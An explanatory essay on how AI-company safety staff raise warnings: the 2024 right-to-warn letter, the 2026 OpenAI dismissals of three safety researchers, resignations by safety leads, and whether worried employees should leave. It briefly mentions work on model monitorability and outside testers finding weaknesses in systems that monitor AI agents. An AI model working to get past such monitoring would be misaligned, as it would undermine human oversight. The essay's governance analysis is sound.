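An investigator and a manager could both think a user had a 1% chance of attacking someone and still disagree about calling the police. The investigator might think mainly of the potential victims, and the manager of the 99 in 100 similar users who would not attack anyone. A board could settle this kind of dispute in advance by deciding how likely an attack must be before the company calls the police. Each year, it could then ask how many users the company had reported and how many reports investigators had wanted but managers had refused.

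Some people would rather not leave the choice to the company. Eby wants a single national threshold for AI companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them.

### The right-to-warn letter

In 2024, a group from OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection for employees who take their concerns to the public after losing an argument inside the company. Several of OpenAI's safety staff had recently left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April, and Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who resigned in May. Sutskever and Leike had jointly led the team working on how to control superintelligence. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to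 promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this practice in May after journalists revealed it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of the two companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws gave them little protection because those laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that banned criticism about risks, support open criticism by staff, and provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

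OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by directors. California's SB 53 has since given some risk staff a legal right to an anonymous channel. The request to let employees disclose confidential information is harder to grant, because a company can't let every employee decide which of its secrets to publish. But if only the company decides, the public may never hear about a danger that its leaders underestimate. Allowing disclosure only after other channels have failed is a sensible compromise, though employees and managers could easily disagree about whether those channels have failed.

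### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

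All three dispute the company's account. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

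OpenAI says its investigation of three safety researchers it fired found repeated violations that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not disclosed what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

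After their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the board in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to its Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that Balesni had coordinated with directors and executives, who supported his work on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its reasoning. If so, some directors had been in direct contact with a safety specialist. It is unclear whether those directors knew about the dismissals beforehand.

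The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which outside contacts are safe, and cautious employees may avoid them all. Fear could also weaken internal warnings. In the earlier example of four managers who each passed 80% of serious concerns upward, lowering that rate to 70% would cut the share that reaches the board from about 41% to 24%. Korbak et al. say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but nobody appears to have measured this.

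Clearer rules might have prevented some of the dispute. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a developer and its outside evaluators agree beforehand on what the evaluators can see and how they must handle it. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if that failed. An employee in Korbak's position would then know what he could share, and the directors would have a source of warnings that didn't depend on employees being willing to speak up.

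Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. OpenAI has not ended that work, and in November it began hosting assessors from METR and other organisations.

### Why Jacob Coxon and David Robinson resigned

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He thought the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though Stanciuc notes that he did not claim it was fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own to develop AI this powerful. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him about the danger, stayed at Anthropic and wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best".

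Coxon complained about the race between companies, not about managers blocking a warning, so a better reporting channel to the board would do little to address the complaint.

David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a 3 October essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture broken. He objected to its reliance on trial and error, looking for problems after release and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable.

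Robinson wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with enough backup systems that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson and OpenAI's leaders could agree on how often failures will happen and still disagree about trial and error, because the method depends on failures staying small enough to learn from. Suppose there is one failure a year, the first costing $1 million and each later one costing ten times the previous one. The first three would together cost $111 million and might teach the company a lot. The fifth would cost $10 billion. A director who judged the method by its first three years would probably think it was working.

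### Whether worried staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks people who prioritise safety should leave frontier AI companies. In an essay for the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model. He also warns that people who stay may deceive themselves. He writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

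Bengio complains that the chief executives haven't acted on what they say about the danger. He writes that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave speeches to the UN Security Council that were very similar to his own. He has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing safer AI, and is recruiting researchers.

Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. If they leave, the board may lose some of that information. Suppose four members of a ten-person safety testing team are very worried. Each of the four has a 20% chance of noticing a particular danger and getting a warning to the board, and each of the other six has a 5% chance. If they act independently, the board has about a 70% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If the four leave and the company replaces them with people like the other six, the chance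 falls to about 40%. The directors might not notice, because the team would be as large as before.

The chance to warn the board is a strong reason to stay only if worried employees are more likely than their replacements to get a warning through. If the four worried testers and their replacements each had a 5% chance, the board would be no less likely to hear a warning after the testers left. A researcher who can speak directly to directors, as Balesni reportedly could, therefore has more reason to stay than one whose reports stop with a manager. Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which colleagues kept to their own work and tried to make it as safe as possible.

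Some people leave to examine AI companies from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public won't support limits on AI progress while it can't see what is happening inside the companies, and that independent checks could improve the companies' incentives.

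Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that employees have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee found several after spending three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. But outsiders often get limited access. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack and could not query the model involved. An employee who moves to an evaluator may be freer to publish but lose access to much of the evidence.

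The threat of resignations may also influence a company more than the resignations themselves. For example, fear of losing more researchers may have contributed to OpenAI's pause in August. Once the most worried people have left, leaders have less reason to fear that others will follow.

### What resignations can show about other employees

A few public resignations are a poor measure of opinion among the people who stay. If five people resign in protest from a company of 2,000, only those five might have been worried, or 1,000 might have been worried and one in 200 of them quit. People who resign may lose their salary, shares and friends, so a resignation is better evidence of how strongly someone feels than of how many colleagues agree. Someone who quits because a company is too cautious is also less likely to make the news.

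Benton writes that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. This suggests that current employees are worried too, not only those who have left, but he worked on the safety team, so his colleagues may have been more worried than the company as a whole.

NPR reports that in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. That is far more than have publicly resigned, and probably includes many people who don't work on safety.

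The petition still doesn't measure opinion across OpenAI's thousands of employees, since those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never read it. A signature also doesn't show that the signer thinks the company's directors underestimate the danger. An employee might trust the board's judgement and want a slowdown because they think no company can safely slow down alone.
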